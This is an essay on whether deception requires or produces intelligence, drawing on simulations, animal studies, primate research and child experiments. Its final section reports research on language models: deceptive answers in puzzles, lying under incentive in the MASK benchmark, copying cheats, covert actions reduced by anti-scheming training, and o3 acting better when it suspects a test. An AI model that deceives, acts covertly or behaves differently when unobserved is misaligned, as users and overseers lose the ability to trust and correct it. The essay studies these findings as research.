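*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ultimatum game to show that too much theorising can also cause needless suspicion. A level-2 receiver knows that a level-1 sender may fake randomness, which protects it against that trick. But it took five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a level-0 receiver took two. The level-2 receiver did even worse against the simple senders that start near zero. A level-1 deceiver would open higher, so it concluded that these senders were random and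 accepted their poor offers. It had no reason to reject one, which would have shown it that the offers could rise.

Reasoning more deeply is therefore not a safe substitute for the ℵ mechanism. However, both accounts of paranoia come from simulations, and neither study tested them on people. Alon and colleagues propose testing them by having people play the game against programs at different levels.

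### Beyond the simulations

The receiver in these simulations knows the payoffs, every kind of simple sender it might meet, and how much chance affects their choices. Alon and colleagues assume that behaviour fitting none of these senders comes from an opponent at a different level, but in a real contest the receiver's list of senders would often be wrong. An opponent that reasons less deeply than expected, or is unexpectedly generous, can also set off the mechanism. The mechanism reveals nothing about the deceiver's plans, so the receiver doesn't learn how to play better against that deceiver next time.

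Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, later tested how well people and language models cope with deeper reasoners, though without the ℵ mechanism. Both played rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. People adapted well to the simplest program, partly to the middle one, and not to the deepest. OpenAI's GPT-5 adapted to all three and outscored people against each. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because people had three seconds for each move and faced all three programs in turn, while each copy of GPT-5 faced only one. In a second game, against a program that anticipated the player's expectations, GPT-5 earned about the same as people.

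Language models can also make a mistake like the level-0 receiver's. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports that when models get questions about nested beliefs wrong, they often rely on evidence for a shallower chain of beliefs. For instance, a model asked what Ann thinks Bob believes might answer with what Bob believes.

Training can make a model better at spotting deceivers. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version of Avalon, a hidden-role game in which two evil players try to sabotage the missions of three good ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of an investigator's reasoning. The investigator considers how each player's behaviour would make sense if he were good and if he were evil, then rates its suspicion of him. For players it already strongly suspects, and only for them, it also considers what they want others to believe. This restriction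 may limit the kind of overthinking that misled the level-2 receiver.

The best trained detector outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 new games. Language models wrote the dialogue for these games in the same way as for the training games, so the detector may partly have learned patterns specific to model-written dialogue. The 20 games played by people better test whether it can recognise human deception, and every trained detector outperformed the untrained model on them.

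## Animals and children: does deception require or produce intelligence?

The deceivers in Alon and colleagues' simulations succeed because they can work out what their targets believe, which suggests a link between deception and intelligence. One claim about that link is that an animal needs intelligence to deceive. Another is that the contest between deceivers and detectors drove the evolution of intelligence. A third is that skill at deceiving measures intelligence, so a species or machine that deceives well must be clever in other ways too. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, deception could have driven the evolution of intelligence even if unintelligent animals also deceive, just as predators may be the reason gazelles are fast even though slow animals also run from them.

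### Deception without reasoning

Male *Photinus* fireflies in North America flash as they fly, and a female ready to mate flashes back after a delay typical of her species. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate these replies and eat the males that approach. The biologist James Lloyd reported in 1975 that a single *Photuris* female can give different replies to males of different species. A firefly may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but the false reply makes the male act as if a mate were waiting.

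Evolution can explain this without any reasoning by the firefly. Females whose flashes happened to resemble the right reply ate better and left more offspring. Males keep responding because a male who ignored every reply would never mate, so approaching is worth the risk as long as enough replies are genuine. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) notes that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication, and that opposing selective forces keep most communication within a species honest.

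Targets of deception can also evolve defences without reasoning. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, and the cuckoo chick throws out the hosts' own eggs. Many hosts remove eggs that look wrong, and cuckoos that specialise in such a host tend to lay eggs resembling the host's. In the 1980s, the zoologists Nick Davies and Michael Brooke put painted model eggs into the nests of many species. Species that cuckoos could exploit often rejected eggs unlike their own, while species unsuitable as hosts, for instance because they nest in small holes, mostly accepted them. The ability to spot foreign eggs therefore seems to have evolved in response to cuckoos.

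A suspicious host can throw out one of its own eggs, the same kind of error as a false positive in a doping test. Reed warblers reject a strange egg more often after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, when the egg is more likely to be a cuckoo's. In the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, each female lays eggs with a distinctive colour and markings, so a parasite can't match every female's eggs with one type of egg.

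The contest between cuckoos and their hosts has produced better egg mimicry and better detection, but no obvious gain in general intelligence. A reed warbler that rejects a slightly odd egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. So a long contest between deceivers and detectors isn't enough by itself to make either side clever.

Some paper wasps punish false signals of strength. In one species, stronger wasps tend to have black facial patterns that are more broken up, and rivals use the patterns to judge whom to fight. The patterns seem to take very few resources to produce, so it is puzzling that weak wasps don't all have them. In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp* (2004), Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered some wasps' faces with paint and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive towards losers with altered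 faces than towards losers with unaltered ones. Tibbetts and Izzo found in 2010 that the aggression depends on a mismatch between face and behaviour. Wasps painted to look strong escaped the extra punishment if a hormone treatment also made them behave like strong wasps. A rival can therefore enforce the signal by testing it, without any idea of what the other wasp intended.

*Catch me if you can*, a study of how wild mice dodge, describes a scale of deception proposed by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The scale runs from fixed appearances, such as daisy spots that look like female flies, through automatic reactions and tricks learned from reward, to acts intended to deceive. Only the last of these clearly requires the deceiver to have some idea of what the target will think.

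Animals can be hard to place on this scale. A male mourning cuttlefish sometimes shows a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body and a female's pattern to a rival male on the other. He does this when courting in front of a single rival, and Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* treats this selectivity as evidence of forethought. But a fixed rule such as "use both patterns when one female and one male are present" would produce the same behaviour. The firefly also adjusts her reply to her audience.

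### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Until the 1980s, most scientists assumed that intelligence had evolved to deal with physical problems, such as finding food and avoiding danger. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) traces the alternative, that intelligence evolved to deal with social problems, to a few earlier writers. Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested in 1953 that social challenges might select for intelligence. In 1966, Alison Jolly observed that lemurs had complicated social lives but little technical skill, and proposed that social life came first and intelligence followed. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the fullest case in 1976. He knew how well captive monkeys solved experimenters' puzzles, but the only comparably hard problem he could see in their natural surroundings was dealing with one another.

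Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected these papers with newer studies in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that the difficulty of living in a social group contributed greatly to the evolution of intelligence. An animal has to compete with companions whose help it may need later, so it gains by remembering who is related to whom and who has helped whom. Despite its name, the hypothesis covers friendship and reconciliation as much as trickery, so evidence about deception tests only part of it.

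Byrne and Whiten became interested in deception while watching baboons. In one case, a baboon fleeing from an aggressive pursuer stopped and stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or another group, although nothing was there. The pursuer stopped to look too and never resumed the chase. In another case, a young baboon screamed when an adult was monopolising good food. His mother, who outranked the adult, rushed over and drove it away, which left the food to him.

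Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, defined tactical deception as an animal's use of a normally honest act in a different context, where it misleads a familiar individual and benefits the deceiver. Familiarity matters because companions can remember. If a baboon stares at an empty horizon too often, its companions will stop paying attention and may also stop being its allies.

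### Counting deceptions

Individual researchers rarely see tactical deception, and primatologists were reluctant to publish single anecdotes, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 of them and pooled the results. The first collection had 75 records, including some that Whiten and Byrne considered dubious, and a larger catalogue followed in 1990.

A raw count of recorded deceptions would mostly reflect how much scientists have studied each species. Suppose researchers have published 300 articles on one monkey and 30 on another, and have recorded ten deceptions by the first and three by the second. The less studied monkey has three times as many recorded deceptions per article. Byrne and Whiten's *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992) adjusted for how much each group had been studied and found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and especially in chimpanzees. It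 found no records for strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs and lorises.

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) compared primates' rates of deception with brain measurements. The comparison covered 18 species from all the major branches of primates, according to Zimmer (2004) in *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that mammals use for much of their learning and planning, had higher rates of deception after correction for how much each species had been observed. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor social group size had a significant effect.

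Byrne and Corp concluded that the correlation between neocortex size and deception in primates was consistent with social challenges having driven the growth of the neocortex. But the correlation would look the same if primates had evolved large brains to find fruit and then used them to deceive one another. The result is better evidence that a large neocortex helps a primate deceive than that deception made the neocortex large.

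A later study, *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011), appears to confirm this. It compared 62 primate species on five measures: tactical deception, tool use, innovation, learning from others, and extracting hidden food. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the rest. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, just as one factor accounts for much of the variation in human test scores. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to have larger brains by most measures and to do better in laboratory tests.

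But Reader and colleagues took their deception data from the same catalogue as Byrne and Corp, so their result is not independent support. A second analysis of the same records can reveal errors in the calculations, but not in the records themselves. If primatologists are quicker to see deception in a chimpanzee than in a lemur, both studies contain that error.

Reader and colleagues collected the other four measures themselves, from more than 4,000 articles, so the study does offer new evidence about whether deception goes with other abilities. Deception had a correlation of 0.74 with the common factor, the weakest of the five measures. The factor therefore accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation in deception (the square of the correlation). Related species may resemble each other only because they inherited the same traits, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.55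 and the share to 30 per cent. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because deception is one of the five measures that make up the factor. A species' record of deception is therefore a rather rough guide to its general intelligence.

Group size was unrelated to the common factor, which is a problem for a purely social explanation of intelligence. However, Reader and colleagues acknowledge that group size is a crude measure of social complexity.

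### Cooperation gives deceivers something to gain

In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) offer a different explanation of why some species deceive more than others. Many animals cooperate only with partners who cooperate in return. This keeps out animals that openly take without giving, but rewards those that can hide it.

Their model has three types of animal. A conditional cooperator gives a partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and tries not to help anyone who doesn't help back. An open defector never helps. A tactical deceiver never helps either, but pays a cost d to conceal this. Cooperators mistakenly help a fraction s of the open defectors they meet. They fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, and when they do recognise one they still help it by mistake with probability s. If a fraction x of the population are cooperators,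 a deceiver's average payoff is

b(q + s − qs)x − d

When b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.1, and cooperators always miss 80 per cent of deceivers, a deceiver among cooperators receives help 84 per cent of the time and earns 1.16, compared with 1 for a cooperator. Deceivers therefore spread until no cooperators remain. Open defectors then take over, because nobody is left to deceive and they don't lose any payoff to concealment. If cooperators miss only half of the deceivers, a deceiver among them earns 0.8, so deceivers can't spread.

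Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson assume that the chance of missing a deceiver equals one minus the share of deceivers in the population. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers.

| | Average payoff when nearly all cooperate | Average payoff when half cooperate and half deceive |
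|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Tactical deceiver | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| Open defector | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In the mixed population, a deceiver meets a cooperator half the time and gets help in 60 per cent of those meetings, so its average payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. If concealment lowered a deceiver's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the share of cooperators would rise to about 68 per cent.

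The model predicts that species with more kinds of cooperation should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, using the same catalogue with later reports added. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Among free-ranging animals, each extra point was associated with roughly two and a half times as many recorded deceptions, after allowing for research effort, shared ancestry and the relative size of the neocortex. Neocortex size had no significant effect.

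This seems to contradict Byrne and Corp, but the estimate for the neocortex was very imprecise. For free-ranging animals it was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. With 24 species, the effects of brains and cooperation are hard to separate. The cooperation scores are also biased, because researchers are more likely to have seen food sharing in a species they have watched for decades. McNally and Jackson say the test provides initial support and is not authoritative.

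The model doesn't require intelligence, because its deceivers follow a fixed strategy, as a firefly could. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperation may have driven the evolution of complex psychological abilities, at least in humans, but this requires the further assumption that clever animals conceal defection better or more easily. The model does account for how much an animal stands to gain, which brain measurements leave out. How often a species deceives depends on motive and opportunity as well as ability, so it may deceive rarely because it has little reason to.

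### Anecdotes, diet and learned tricks

All these comparisons rest on anecdotes. The primatologist who saw each act also judged whether it was deceptive, and may have expected chimpanzees to be cunning. Whiten and Byrne raised this problem themselves, asking whether chimpanzees are special or whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness. The catalogue is also biased in the opposite direction, because it omits any deception that fooled the observer as well as the target.

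Lefebvre (2010) defends such counts in *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild*. Byrne and Whiten asked their informants which species had *not* deceived despite years of observation, so a species' absence from the catalogue is not just missing data. Independent raters who sort reports of innovation and similar behaviour agree well, with scores between 0.82 and 0.95. Reader and colleagues found much the same pattern after they removed the great apes, the animals observers are most likely to overrate.

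These replies deal with some biases better than others. Two readers can agree that a report describes deception and both be wrong, because they have only the observer's account. Correcting for the number of articles doesn't help either if observers interpret the same behaviour differently in different species. Removing the great apes is the most convincing check, although primatologists may also favour some monkey species over others.

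Diet is a rival explanation for large brains. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and other measures of social life predicted little. Fruit may take more intelligence to find, since it ripens at different times in different places, or it may supply more energy for a large brain.

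Byrne replies that brain size relative to body size is the wrong measure. The absolute number of neurons and connections is a better guide to what a brain can do, just as a computer's power depends on how many components it has, whatever the size of its case. Two species of different sizes can have the same relative brain size but very different numbers of spare neurons. A relatively large brain shows that a species uses a lot of energy to support it. By absolute measures, brain size does tend to increase with group size among primates and some other mammals that live in lasting groups.

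The reply is reasonable, but it makes the social explanation harder to test, because large animals have large brains for many reasons. It also doesn't restore the link with deception in McNally and Jackson's data. They repeated their analysis with absolute neocortex volume and again found no significant effect.

Elsewhere, Byrne says he no longer thinks that social life could completely explain differences in intelligence between species. Great apes outperform monkeys at understanding other minds, yet many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape. The apes, like some crows, stand out for their technical skill in getting and preparing food. Supporters of the hypothesis have argued that groups which keep splitting and re-forming are harder to live in than their size suggests. That fits chimpanzees, but spider monkeys also live in such groups and have shown no sign of understanding other minds,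 while gorillas usually live in stable groups and seem as capable as other apes.

Some newer evidence is more favourable. Byrne cites a 2018 study of Australian magpies in which birds from larger groups did better on learning tests, and better learners reproduced more successfully. Because the study compares individuals of one species, it avoids many of the problems of comparing lemurs with apes. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) reports that understanding others' intentions and holding back impulses both correlate with brain size and with the size and closeness of social groups, but data exist for only a few well-studied species. The paper attributes the continuing debate partly to how little researchers know about the problems wild primates face.

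### Must a deceiver model its target?

There is a simple argument that deception requires theory of mind. To mislead someone, a deceiver has to choose an act that will give the target a false belief. This means predicting how the act will affect the target's beliefs, which requires a model of the target's mind.

The argument is weak because a deceiver need not predict the effect of its act. The female firefly's act evolved through natural selection. An animal can also repeat whatever worked last time. The young baboon may once have screamed because an adult really did threaten him near food, and found that his mother's arrival left the food free. He could then scream near food again without thinking about what his mother believed. Byrne thinks most records of primate deception can be explained this way, as long as the animal knows its companions well and can learn from very few trials. Byrd's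 trading program learned to use social media posts in much the same way.

Primate deception still requires intelligence, though of a less dramatic kind. Byrne described the skill it requires as rapid learning about many individuals, their kinship and their past dealings (*Monkeying around*, University of St Andrews, 2004). If he is right, a larger neocortex could help.

Successfully predicting what others will do doesn't show that an animal understands their beliefs. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can learn how others react, or consider what it would do in their place, without representing their false beliefs. A raven that pretends to hide food while keeping it in its beak might know only that other ravens search wherever they have seen that movement.

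The best observations rule out some of the simpler explanations. The primatologist Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes edging about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she began to groom a young male. The group's leader, who often didn't tolerate such grooming, could see her back and the top of her head from where he sat, but not her hands or the young male. If she had followed a rule like "move until I can't see him", she would have hidden completely. Whiten and Byrne conclude that she took account of what the leader could see from his position. They contrast her with a courting male chimpanzee who covered his erection with his hands when an older male appeared. A habit of covering it in company would explain his behaviour just as well.

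An animal can know what another animal sees without knowing what it falsely believes, and this was one baboon on one occasion. A model of the target should matter most when the deceiver cannot practise. An animal that tries to steal food a hundred times can learn by trial and error, but the planners of the Normandy landings had one attempt and had to predict how the Germans would react.

### Children who learn to lie

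Experimenters can change children's understanding of other minds and see whether the children then deceive more, but they can't run a similar experiment on the evolution of primates.

Children start to lie early. In a common test, an experimenter puts a toy behind a child's back, asks her not to peek and leaves the room. Most young children peek. Of those who do, about half of three-year-olds and most older children deny it when the experimenter returns and asks. The experimenter then asks what the toy might be, and many young liars give themselves away by naming it correctly. A child can deny peeking with one word, but to keep up the lie she has to work out what she would know if she hadn't peeked. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee found in 2008 that children who were better at reasoning about beliefs about beliefs were also better at feigning ignorance.

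These are only correlations, and older children differ from younger ones in many ways. Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). A child hid a treat under one of two cups while an adult wasn't looking. The adult then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child indicated. If the treat wasn't there, the child kept it. A few dozen three-year-olds who had failed to deceive the adult continued in the experiment. Half, chosen at random, had training about minds, learning for example that someone who hasn't looked inside a box can be wrong about its contents. The others had training about physical quantities, such as whether spreading out a row of objects changes their number.

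Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and significantly more than the others. The difference lasted more than a month. Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, this is much better evidence that theory of mind *helps* a deceiver than any comparison between species is.

It doesn't show that theory of mind is necessary, because a child could win every round with the rule "point to the empty cup". In another experiment by Ding's group, published in 2018, children a little under three played a similar game ten days in a row without any training about minds. Hardly any could deceive at first, but most had discovered how by the tenth day. Those with better theory of mind and self-control discovered it faster. Self-control matters because a small child who knows where a treat is finds it hard not to point at it.

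Deception may also produce intelligence. In *Learning to deceive has cognitive benefits* (2018), Ding and colleagues taught young children to deceive in a hiding game over four days, while others played the game without being taught. The children taught to deceive improved more on tests of self-control and theory of mind. This is the most direct evidence that deceiving can produce mental skills, but a few days of practice in a few children can't establish that deception had such an effect over millions of years of evolution.

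In children, too, the ability to lie does not always lead to lying. Two 2021 reviews that pooled many earlier studies found correlations of only about 0.2 between theory of mind and lying, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in lying between children. Many children who could lie well evidently choose not to, because they think it wrong or expect to be caught.

### Do more capable language models deceive more?

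The same distinction between ability and willingness matters for language models, and tests often mix the two.

In language models, the ability to deceive seems to grow with general capability. Thilo Hagendorff (2024), in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, gave models written puzzles much like the children's hiding game. In one type, a burglar asks which room contains something valuable, and the model must say which room it would point to. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 99 per cent of the time, while much older models did so far less often. GPT-4 had more trouble when the burglar expected a trick.

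Willingness is harder to measure, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first asked a model a question neutrally, to find out what it believed, and then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else, such as acting as a company's publicist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, which is close to Sobel's definition. Across 30 models, those trained with more computing power answered more of the neutral questions correctly but were no more honest and, if anything, lied more.

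This doesn't necessarily mean that capability makes models dishonest. In many of these situations the instructions encourage the lie, and a more capable model may simply be better at doing what they imply. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since changed how they train models.

Training can greatly change a model's willingness to deceive while leaving its abilities much the same. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught the model o3 to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information from the user. Its rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

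In the 2026 studies, models also differed widely in ways that capability doesn't explain. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna readily copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5, also a recent and capable model, did not. Copying a cheat isn't always deception, but an inability to cheat is very unlikely to explain Opus's behavior. In Olson and colleagues' card game, the most successful deceiver was one of the least willing to deceive. But in Ying and colleagues' bidding contest, all six models made false claims in most sessions, so a strong enough incentive may hide differences in willingness.

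Part of the fall in o3's covert actions after training against them may reflect a better ability to recognise tests. After the training, its reasoning more often included statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The model might therefore behave less well when it does not detect a test.
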